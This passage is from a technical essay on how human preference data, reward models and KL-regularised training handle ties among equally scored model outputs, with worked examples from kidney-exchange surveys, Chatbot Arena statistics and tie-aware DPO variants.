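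Combining preference with the metric in a weighted sum also avoids circular rankings. Each candidate's total doesn't depend on the other candidates, so adding W can make W the winner but can't reverse the order of X, Y and Z. The developers have to choose a weight instead of a tolerance, and sampling error still affects the totals, but a 2-point lead that arises by chance counts for only 2 points.

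## Do human preferences single out a best output?

Strict priority and combined rewards both use a preference score, u(y), and a finite list of scores always has a highest value. But reviewers supply comparisons, which may not fit any list of scores. A reviewer might prefer program A to B, B to C and C to A, or be unable to rank two programs. The reviewer may then have no favourite, or several.

### When a tie set has a best output

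We write y ≻ y′ if a reviewer strictly prefers y to y′, and call an output unbeaten if the reviewer prefers no other available output to it. A finite tie set has at least one unbeaten output if the preferences contain no cycle. We can find one by starting at any output and repeatedly moving to one the reviewer prefers. Without cycles, this search never revisits an output, so it must stop, and it can stop only at an unbeaten output. With infinitely many outputs, the search might never stop. For example, if a reviewer always prefers a program with one more comment, the preferences contain no cycle, but no program is unbeaten.

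Human preferences single out one best output only if it ranks above every other output, either directly or through a chain such as A ≻ B ≻ C. If some other output doesn't rank below it, a search that starts from that output and keeps moving to preferred ones will end at a different unbeaten output.

| Preferences among three programs | Unbeaten |
|---|---|
| B ≻ A and B ≻ C | B |
| B ≻ A and C ≻ A, with no preference between B and C | B and C |
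| A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A | None |

### Choosing a policy instead of an output

Training selects a policy, which may produce many different outputs, and a clear ranking of outputs doesn't guarantee a clear ranking of policies. Suppose reviewers rank nine outputs from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three policies each produce three of those outputs with equal probability.

| Policy | Ranks of its outputs | Result |
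|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | Beats Q in 5 of 9 pairings |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | Beats R in 5 of 9 pairings |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | Beats P in 5 of 9 pairings |

*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes a popular criterion that ranks one policy above another if it is more likely to produce the better result. It notes that this criterion can lead to cycles, so that "optimal" has no clear meaning. Here the criterion ranks P above Q, Q above R and R above P, even though the ranking of outputs has no cycle. All three policies have the same average rank, 5.

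Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, identify conditions under which this cannot happen. They study an agent that acts a limited number of times, with finitely many possible actions and observations. Each policy leads to a probability distribution over complete histories, and people's preferences rank these distributions. A policy is optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every point the agent could reach. The preferences must satisfy three conditions:

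- Totality: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.
- Consistency: if B is at least as good as A, this remains true after mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportion.

Consistency means that if A ⪯ B, then αA + (1 − α)C ⪯ αB + (1 − α)C for every α between 0 and 1.

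Their counterexample shows that totality and transitivity alone are not enough. An agent acts twice, choosing action 0 or action 1 each time, and a fair coin is flipped after each action. People like action 1 if every history in the distribution begins with action 0 followed by heads, and dislike it otherwise. At the start, no policy can guarantee heads, so the best plan is to take action 0 twice. But if the agent takes action 0 and the coin lands heads, every possible history now begins that way, and action 1 becomes the better choice, so no policy is best at both points. The preferences violate consistency because mixing in even a small chance of tails reverses the order of the two actions.

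This example has a plan that is best when judged at the start, but it stops being best once the coin lands. Someone who intends to judge the policy only at the start could still use that plan.

When all three conditions hold, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that there is an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. There may be others, since any policy that uses only the best actions at each point is optimal. If programs A, B and C are equally good, a policy that always writes A and one that writes each a third of the time are both optimal. Giving one expected score strict priority over another also meets the conditions, even though a single reward function generally can't express this priority.

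An agent with limited memory may be unable to follow any optimal policy. It needs an action that is best in all the situations it cannot tell apart, and there may be none.

People can also care about a policy in ways that comparisons of single outputs don't reveal. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe someone who wants two items to be split almost equally between two recipients, a and b, with slightly more for a. When asked about either item alone, the person leans towards a, because leaving a with nothing would be slightly worse than leaving b with nothing. A system that learns from these answers gives both items to a, although the person wanted each recipient to get one. The same problem could arise in a kidney exchange if people's choice between two patients depends on who received the previous ten kidneys.

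### A lottery that nothing beats on average

When preferences run in a circle, a system can pick an output at random. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If the system always returns the same program, most people prefer some other program to it. Now suppose it returns A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. Compared with a rival that always returns A, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the lottery's program is

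0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5

counting two identical programs as half a win. The result is also 0.5 against B and against C, so no program or mixture of programs beats this lottery on average. In a cycle of three, each program's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 40% because B leads C by 40 points, while C gets only 20% because A leads B by 20.

Social choice theorists call this a maximal lottery, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) calls it a von Neumann winner. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), one always exists for a finite set of responses and is usually unique. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always selects it.

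*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the idea to language models. It starts from a model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. This avoids a limitation of reward models. Models based on scores assume that preferences are transitive, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model were fitted to 100 comparisons of each pair in the example above. It would give B the highest score, because B wins 110 of its 200 comparisons, while C wins 100 and A wins 90. A system that only maximized this score would always return B, even though 60% of people prefer A to B.

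A lottery may give two users different programs for the same request, which makes the system harder to test and its choices harder to explain. The guarantee also holds only on average, before the draw, so once the system has returned B, 60% of people would still prefer A.

A maximal lottery doesn't divide outcomes in proportion to support, either. If 51% of people prefer A to each alternative, it returns A every time, and the other 49% gain nothing from the system's ability to randomize. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that when no response beats all the others, a fixed choice cannot capture the lack of consensus. That objection also seems to apply to always choosing a response that wins by 51% to 49%.

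### Indifference and incomparability

Two reviewers may both report no preference between programs B and C, but for different reasons. One considers the programs equally good. The other thinks B is much easier to read and C much easier to extend, and cannot say which matters more.

The small-improvement test distinguishes equally good programs from incomparable ones. A researcher makes a small improvement to B, such as correcting a confusing comment, and asks the reviewer to compare the result, B⁺, with C. A reviewer who finds B and C equally good will pick B⁺, because anything better than B must also be better than C. A reviewer who agrees that B⁺ is better than B but still cannot rank B⁺ against C finds B and C incomparable. The improvement has to be large enough to notice, since otherwise the reviewer might fail to choose only because they missed it.

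The difference matters when a system treats unranked outputs as interchangeable. If B equals C and C equals D, then B equals D, but incomparability does not carry over in this way. The second reviewer cannot rank C against either B⁺ or B, but clearly prefers B⁺ to B. The system could replace B⁺ with C, then C with B, and end with a program the reviewer considers worse than the original.

### What people mean when they decline to choose

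Surveys often hide this difference by making people choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. Participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, and another 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
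|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 votes | 149 votes | Not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 votes | 74 votes | 275 votes |

The more popular patient received 83% of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could also flip a coin, this patient received 89% excluding the flips, or 77% counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues found that both figures differed significantly from 83% (p < 0.01). However, each person cast 15 votes, so the votes are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent may overstate the significance.

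If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. So people who decline to choose can still have a leaning. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that training on people's selections still leads to a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. Judging by the kidney votes, it seems unsafe to assume that people who merely decline to choose would do the same.

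McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most people who could flip a coin did so. They evidently noticed the extra drink but may have thought it too trivial to decide who gets a kidney. A forced choice would have recorded this as a strong preference for the patient who drank less.

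In a larger study, two groups of 132 people each made 40 comparisons between patients with different ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents. Only one group could flip a coin, and 106 of its members did so at least once. The researchers fitted several explanations to each person's answers:

| Explanation for flipping a coin | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are nearly equal in value | 29 |
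| Both patients are highly desirable choices | 22 |
| The patients are very different in value | 11 |
| Neither patient is a desirable enough choice | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted another 30 people best, and two simpler models fitted the remaining six. The usual assumption, that people decline to choose when options are nearly equal, was the best explanation for only about a quarter of participants. Each model was fitted to just 20 answers per person, so the evidence about any one person is weak. People might also choose the coin flip either because they are indifferent or because they cannot compare the options, so it does not distinguish between the two.

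### What happens when both states count as indecision

Flanigan and Si model indifference and conflict differently. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities and adds up the evidence for each option separately. Let s⁺ be the evidence for B and s⁻ the evidence for C. The person is indifferent if the total, s⁺ + s⁻, is below a threshold, because nothing important separates the options. The person is conflicted if the total reaches the threshold but the difference, |s⁺ − s⁻|, is too small a share of the total.

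Suppose the threshold on the total is 0.25, and the difference must be at least 25% of the total to produce a decision.

| Two programs | s⁺ | s⁻ | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They differ only in variable names | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | Indifferent |
| The same pair after improving B | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 | Prefers B |
| B is more readable, C uses less memory | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | Conflicted |
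| The same pair after improving B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Conflicted |

The same improvement settles one choice but not the other. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in score, so it would treat the two original pairs alike, and the two improved pairs alike. However, the model's indifference is looser than the kind the small-improvement test detects, because an improvement of only 0.05 would leave the person undecided about both pairs.

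Real people seem to experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. They found signs of indecision, such as hesitation or discomfort, in 18 of the 20. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

The researchers then simulated 40 people who gave different weights to five features. A learner chose which comparisons to ask each person about and estimated their weights. When undecided people had to answer, they flipped a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed that answers followed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Its choices lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the available value on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst case.

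Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. At thresholds of 0.4, the total error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. It was 0.16 when people had to choose and always answered as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. These results may be optimistic because the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, whereas real people might use the option to avoid a tiring question.

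Recording indifference and conflict as a single kind of indecision made almost no difference to how fast the learner found the weights, but it loses information about how to use them. An indifferent person would accept either option, so a developer could choose the cheaper one or the one another group prefers, whereas a conflicted person finds the choice morally difficult. A developer who sees only "undecided" cannot tell which choices to leave to a random draw and which to discuss with the people affected.

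### When a group has no favourite

A group of as few as three reviewers may not have a complete and consistent ranking, even if every reviewer in it does. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that combining transitive individual preferences can produce intransitive group preferences.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
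| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each program therefore loses to another by two votes to one. A single reviewer can have the same problem if they judge programs on three criteria and prefer whichever wins on two.

If three voters each ranked three outputs at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6% of the time. Real voters' rankings are not random, and some kinds of disagreement cannot produce a cycle. Suppose an odd number of reviewers differ only on how many comments a program should have, and each likes a program less the further its comment count is from their ideal. The median reviewer's favourite then beats every alternative. Cycles become possible when people disagree about several things at once, such as readability, memory use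 and style.

No voting rule can always choose a single winner while treating all voters alike and all options alike. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A in the table gives voter 1 voter 2's old ranking, voter 2 voter 3's, and voter 3 voter 1's. The set of rankings is unchanged, so a rule that treats all voters alike must choose the same winner as before. But a rule that treats all options alike must rename the winner too, so if A won before, B must win now. Every program's name changes, so no single winner can meet both requirements.

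A committee can avoid this problem by giving its chair a casting vote, which treats voters unequally, or by keeping the existing program unless a majority agrees on a replacement, which treats options unequally. It can also declare all three programs joint winners, or pick one at random with equal probability.

### Kidney exchange without a common ranking

The original kidney exchange study fitted one set of scores to everyone's choices, so when breaking ties, its algorithm always gave priority to a young, healthy patient who rarely drank. Some respondents disagreed. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same survey data but estimated a distribution of preferences. In the model, each person has their own weights on age, drinking and cancer history, and these weights follow a normal distribution across the population.

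Whenever a new patient-donor pair enters the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients to whom that donor could give a kidney. The weights represent the views of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's. As before, the scores only break ties between solutions that allow the most transplants.

Freedman ran 50 five-year simulations of each algorithm. The ranks in the table, from 1 to 8, show where the recipient's profile stood in the ranking drawn for that donor.

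| How the algorithm breaks ties | Median of the average rank |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all patients | 4.06 |
| One set of scores | 3.66 |
| Scores drawn from a distribution | 3.24 |

All three algorithms matched about 62% of patients, but not the same ones. The algorithm that used one set of scores almost always matched patients with the most popular profile. The algorithm that drew scores from the distribution also favoured popular profiles, but less strongly, because it occasionally drew scores that put other patients first. Its match rate for each profile fell between those of the other two algorithms.

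The better ranks are weak evidence that the method satisfies people more. Freedman measured rank with the same randomly drawn preferences that the algorithm used to choose matches, so an algorithm that followed them was likely to score best. A stronger test would be to ask new respondents to judge the resulting matches. The method changes who gets a kidney regardless of how rank is measured, and this change matters most to patients whose profiles few people put first.

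Sampling from people's preferences also differs from using a maximal lottery. According to the original scores, a majority prefers the most popular profile to each of the others, so a maximal lottery over single patients would always choose it. Freedman's method sometimes chooses the patient a minority prefers. Which method is fairer depends on whether a majority should decide every tie or only its share of them.

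### What a further tie-breaking rule can repair

If several outputs are unbeaten and people are indifferent among them, a coin flip is enough to choose one. Picking the shortest program, or the first one the model produced, would work just as well.

When preferences form a cycle, the same rules still return an output, but the person or the majority always prefers a specific alternative to it. If the rule is alphabetical, A wins because of its name, and renaming the programs would change the result. A lottery at least makes the arbitrariness public and gives each program a defensible chance, but the person or the majority still prefers another program to the one drawn.

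When outputs are incomparable, a further rule can avoid clear mistakes by first removing any output that ranks below another available one, such as B when B⁺ is available. The rule then chooses between B⁺ and C without resolving the reviewer's conflict between readability and ease of extension. That may be acceptable when someone has to decide quickly. But if developers later record the choice as a human preference and train a model on it, the model will learn a ranking the reviewer never had.

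## Can preference data and reward models tell tied outputs apart?

If people prefer program B to program C, a developer can learn this only from their votes or from a reward model trained on similar votes. Both become less reliable as the programs get closer in quality. Programs in a tie set are often close because the metric has already removed the ones that differ most obviously.

### How many judgments a close preference takes

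If people had no preference, B would win about half of its comparisons with C. Let δ be the distance between B's true win rate and one half, so that a 70/30 preference has δ = 0.2. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximate formula for the number of comparisons needed to detect the preference:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90% power. Power is the test's chance of detecting a preference that exists.

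| True preference | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 49 | 66 |
| 60/40 | 196 | 263 |
| 55/45 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 51/49 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

A slightly more exact formula, which accounts for the smaller variance of lopsided votes, gives 47 comparisons for a 70/30 preference and about 780 for 55/45, both at 80% power. With either formula, halving δ roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

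Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Of the 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, six had a δ of 0.1 or less, and a typical one of these would need about 500 votes for 90% power. The median of all 34 pairs would need 26 votes, partly because pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes. On BigCodeArena, where users can run the code before they vote, 27 of 66 model pairs had a δ of 0.1 or less. That share is rough because some of these pairs had as few as ten votes.

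All these figures compare models over many prompts, whereas choosing from a tie set means comparing two particular outputs. The Arena data offer little direct help, because almost every vote on a pair of models concerned a different prompt. If people prefer one output to another by 55% to 45%, a single vote will favour the less popular output 45% of the time. To find out whether people prefer B to C, a developer would need hundreds of them to read the same two programs.

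Failing to find a preference doesn't show that two outputs are tied. If 100 reviewers split evenly between outputs A and B, the 95% confidence interval for B's win rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so the true preference could still be close to 60/40. Narrowing the interval to between 45% and 55% would take about 385 votes. An inconclusive vote is therefore not enough evidence to label a pair as a tie in training data.

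Extra votes also add less if reviewers share the same influences. When any two votes have a correlation of ρ, n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, no number of votes is worth more than 100 independent ones, which is enough to detect a 70/30 preference but not a 55/45 one. Lee found almost no correlation in the Arena data. But the check looked for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and hardly any prompt had two votes for the same pair of models. Hundreds of reviewers reading the same two programs under the same instructions could be much more alike.

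Pooling votes from different tasks is cheaper. Developers could ask whether programs with comments beat programs without them across 800 tasks, with one vote on each. This would show whether people generally prefer comments, but not whether comments improve program B. The results would also depend on which tasks they chose. For the same pairs of models, Lee found that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. Lee also proves that when the differences are spread evenly over many types of prompt, no way of distributing votes among the types does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to its share of prompts.

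### Why counts of ties differ

Voters who can report a tie do so more often when the preference is weak. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% across the well-sampled Arena pairs, and 21.1% across those with a δ of 0.1 or less. Other counts are much higher or lower. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) report that 29.4% of the votes in one dataset of Arena conversations were ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) asked two language models which pairs in a dataset of over 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic were equally good, and the two models' counts were very different.

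| Data | Who judged | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 34 model pairs | Users | 11.4% (median) |
| Chatbot Arena, close pairs only | Users | 21.1% (median) |
| Arena conversations | Users | 29.4% |
| UltraFeedback, identical scores | GPT-4 | 17.0% |
| Anthropic comparisons | Llama 3 | about 0.5% |
| Anthropic comparisons | Qwen2 | about 2.2% |

The first and third rows differ partly because they measure different things. The median over 34 pairs counts each pair once, however many votes it has, and excludes pairs with fewer than 200 decisive votes, while the 29.4% is a share of all the votes in a dataset. The definition of a tie can also matter. BigCodeArena lets users choose between "Tie" and "Both Bad", and a count that combines the two will be higher than a count of "Tie" alone. A developer choosing from a tie set can use either program if both are equally good, but should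 generate more if both are bad.

The tie rates in the other rows depend on the judge. GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback response, so the number of ties depends on how fine the scale is. Llama 3 and Qwen2 judged the same pairs using the same yes-or-no question, but one produced four times as many ties as the other. A developer can't treat any of these rates as the share of outputs that are equal in value.

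### Modelling a "no preference" answer

The Bradley-Terry model allows only a win or a loss, so many developers discard ties. This can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose ten reviewers choose program B, five choose program C and 85 report no preference. Without the ties, B appears twice as popular as C. Counting each tie as half a win for each program gives B 52.5% of the vote, which is closer to what the reviewers reported.

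Two extensions of Bradley-Terry from around 1970 give ties their own probability instead. Let d be the preference score of the first output minus that of the second. The Rao-Kupper model adds a threshold, α, that a difference must exceed before a judge will notice it:

P(first wins) = σ(d − α)
P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model uses a parameter ν:

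P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))
P(tie) = 2ν exp(−d/2) × P(first wins)

The tie parameter controls how often people report a tie between outputs of equal value. The probability of a tie between such outputs is (exp(α) − 1)/(exp(α) + 1) under Rao-Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) under Davidson. When the parameter is zero, both models reduce to Bradley-Terry. The table uses α ≈ 1.10 and ν = 1, so that equally good outputs tie half the time under both models.

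| Score difference d | Rao-Kupper: better wins | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: better wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

As the difference between two outputs' scores grows, the probability of a tie falls faster in the Rao-Kupper model than in the Davidson model. The Davidson model keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley-Terry, so allowing ties lowers both outputs' chances of winning by the same proportion.

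With either model, a "no preference" answer pulls the two scores together, which is right for a reviewer who finds B and C equally good. A reviewer who cannot decide whether B's readability matters more than C's speed gives the same answer, and the model treats the programs as nearly equal for that reviewer too.

Liu and colleagues analyze the case where people's preferences follow the Rao-Kupper model but the annotation form doesn't allow ties. They assume that people who would have reported a tie choose at random. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these forced choices then underestimates every difference. At the setting in the table, it estimates a true difference of 2 as about 1.6 and shrinks small differences to about three quarters of their size.

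The error does not change the order of the outputs, so a developer who uses preferences only to break ties would still pick the same program. It matters more for a reward that combines preference with the metric, because it shrinks some differences more than others and so changes how much weight preference gets relative to the metric. The assumption that undecided people choose at random is also doubtful, since those in the kidney survey seem to have leaned one way when they had to choose.

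### What training with a tie outcome achieved

Three papers from 2024 add a tie outcome to the loss function used to train language models. For a pair with a clear winner, training raises the probability of that win. For a tied pair, it raises the probability of a tie, which pushes the difference between the two outputs' scores towards zero.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tests this on translation and summarization. For translation, the researchers used a model to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, lowered the quality of the model's output. When they added the tied pairs using either tie model,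 quality was about the same as after DPO on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the reference model.

They also tested whether the trained models could recognize ties among translations outside the training data. The table shows the results for the Rao-Kupper rule with the weakest of three penalties for moving away from the reference model.

| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized |
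|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties labelled as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper loss, with ties | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The first row is the most worrying result for breaking ties with a learned preference. After training on clear pairs alone, the model usually gave one translation in a tied pair a probability of winning close to 1 and the other close to 0. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses, so they also trained on this kind of data. A confident choice between two close outputs may therefore reflect the training data more than the outputs. But the translations were tied by close scores on an automatic metric, not by value, so the model could sometimes have detected a real difference that the metric missed.

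Liu and colleagues used ties identified by two judge models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and trained each model on the other's labels. The loss with a tie outcome did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data grew, and it clearly outperformed DPO when all the pairs were ties. The advantage was smaller with Qwen2's ties, perhaps because Qwen2 labelled too many pairs as ties. The researchers name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of their work.

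Guo and colleagues had some human-labelled ties because one of their experiments used Chatbot Arena votes. Their method, TODO, adds a Rao-Kupper tie outcome to DPO. The table shows how accurately TODO predicts the winner in test data.

| Method | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.47% | 76.33% |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 76.80% | 78.47% |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.53% | 77.87% |

Adding ties made DPO worse and TODO better, but TODO gained 1.67 points with α = 0.1 and only 0.34 with α = 0.5. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores defined the ties, adding them slightly lowered the accuracy of both methods. These results are some evidence that ties from human voters contain useful information. However, they measure how well a model predicts winners, not whether it can recognize a tie or choose well between tied outputs.

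The three papers also assume very different tie rates. The values of α in the table imply that people call a tie between equally good outputs 5% or 24% of the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* assumes 50%, and the setting in Liu and colleagues' main experiments implies 67%. A developer with human-labelled ties could estimate the parameter from the data instead.

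### A benchmark that rewards indifference

A reward model that separates good answers from bad ones may still have strong and arbitrary preferences among the good ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) includes a test for this. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and one category, Ties, consists of 102 questions with several right answers each. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven right answers and many wrong ones.

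The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose three reward models score "red" and "green", which are right, and "brown", which is wrong:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Brown | Right above wrong? | Gap larger than spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 2 | Yes | Yes (3 against 0) |
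| Second | 8 | 5 | 3 | Yes | No (2 against 3) |
| Third | 8 | 2 | 4 | No | No |

The second model would always score "green" above "brown", but training on its scores would push a model from "green" to "red" more strongly than from "brown" to "green". Malik and colleagues want the signal for correctness to be stronger than any signal that would reduce the variety of correct answers.

In the 2025 results, the 21 leading models scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on Ties. The model with the best overall average scored 81.2, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee a high score on Ties. These results are more than a year old and don't cover newer models.

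A reward model that scores well on Ties also isn't necessarily good at breaking ties. A model that gives every right answer the same score passes both conditions but is useless for choosing among programs A, B and C. The second condition could also fail a model for strongly preferring B because it is easier to read, even though the developers want that preference.

This penalty is reasonable for questions like the one about the rainbow, where nobody should care which right answer the model gives, but less so when right answers differ in ways that people care about. Under strict priority, a checker has already removed the wrong programs, so it doesn't matter how far below B the reward model would have put them. To evaluate a tie-breaker, developers would need two sets of questions, one where the right answers are equally good and one where careful reviewers agree on which right answer is best.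 A useful reward model would give the right answers nearly equal scores in the first set and rank them correctly in the second.

### What selecting on error costs

Suppose a reward model scores 16 equally good programs, and its errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The highest score will be too high by about 1.77 points on average, and choosing the program that received it is no better than choosing one at random.

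Now let the programs' true quality vary too, with a standard deviation of s, while the errors keep a standard deviation of 1. If quality is also normally distributed, choosing the highest score captures

s / √(s² + 1)

of the gain from choosing the truly best program. With s = 0.5, so that quality varies half as much as the error, this is about 45%. The share doesn't depend on the number of programs.

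| Programs | Possible gain | Gain from choosing the top score | Error in the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 2.24 |

Sampling more programs still helps, but at this level of noise the error in the winner's score is always four times the real gain. A developer who judges the method by the winner's score will greatly overestimate how much it helps.

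A reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 2 across all the programs a model writes, and that the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then picks the better of two random programs about 85% of the time. If the tests remove most of the variation, so that quality among the tied programs has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same reward model is right only about 65% of the time, because the differences in quality are much smaller while its errors are just as large.

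When the metric takes strict priority, random errors in the reward model can make the choice among tied programs arbitrary but can't lower the metric score, because tied programs all have the same score. With a combined reward, those errors can also select a program with a lower metric score. Suppose 16 programs each pass 19 of 20 tests, one passes all 20, and reviewers would like all 17 equally. If the reward model's score has a weight of 0.05, the largest error among the 16 adds about 0.09 on average, while failing a test subtracts only 0.05, so a program that fails a test will usually win.

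Averaging several reward models helps to the extent that their errors are independent. With s = 0.5, averaging four models with fully independent errors raises the captured share of the gain from 45% to 71%. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, the share rises only to 53%. Models trained on the same human comparisons are likely to share many errors.

Disagreement between reward models can still show when a choice is close to a coin flip. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The average difference in score was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the models, so the winning response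 depended on the model used.

However, a small average difference does not prove a value tie. In another of their examples, two responses about the themes of *Oliver Twist* had an average difference of 0.0. One lists several themes, such as the temptations of London and Oliver as a victim of a harsh society. The other rambles about homelessness and what people want for their children. Many readers would probably prefer the first, and if so, averaging across the ten models hid a real difference.

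### What decides a close comparison

When two outputs are nearly equal in quality, features unrelated to quality have more influence on the choice. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website that has collected over 250,000 votes on pairs of chatbot responses. They warn that users may favour responses that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that contain more emojis, even when the information is equally good. Users can also give too much weight to the opening of a response, and some may not read both responses before voting. A liking for familiar text could influence votes in the same way.

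Termignon and colleagues don't measure how often any of these features decides a vote, let alone a close one. The website requires no account and doesn't collect users' age, education or profession, so we can't tell from the votes whether a taste for long answers is widespread or comes from a particular group. In the kidney survey, one extra drink a week settled most forced choices, which is more direct evidence that a minor feature can decide a close choice.

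Close comparisons are very vulnerable to bias. For example, suppose reviewers follow the Bradley-Terry model but give the longer of two programs an undeserved bonus of 0.4, and the shorter program is better.

| True lead of the better program | Share who choose it without the bias | Share who choose it with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% |

The bias hardly matters in the first row, but it reverses the majority in the second. More votes would not correct this, since with 785 comparisons the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant preference for the worse program. A reward model trained on such votes could learn the same bias and apply it to every tie set it scores.

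Developers can measure this kind of bias by showing reviewers two versions of the same program that differ only in padding. A bonus of 0.4 would make about 60% of reviewers choose the longer version, and detecting that would take roughly 200 votes. If a longer program then beats a shorter one by less than 60 to 40, length could explain its whole lead. The test works only if the padding is worthless, because a preference for comments that help people understand the code may be a good reason to choose the longer version.

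## What does training do to ties that nobody breaks on purpose?

A developer who has too few votes to rank programs B and C can leave them unranked and train on test results alone. The trained model will still write one more often than the other. Which one depends partly on the reference model and partly on randomness in the training run.

### What the KL penalty does to a tie

With a KL penalty of strength β, the formula from the first section gives the best policy's ratio between two outputs as

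π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 for any β. Suppose a reference model writes three correct programs in the ratio 6:3:1. The table shows how the best policy divides its probability among them.

| Rewards and penalty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, any β above 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Bonus of 0.1 for the third, β = 0.05 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
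| Bonus of 0.1 for the third, β = 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

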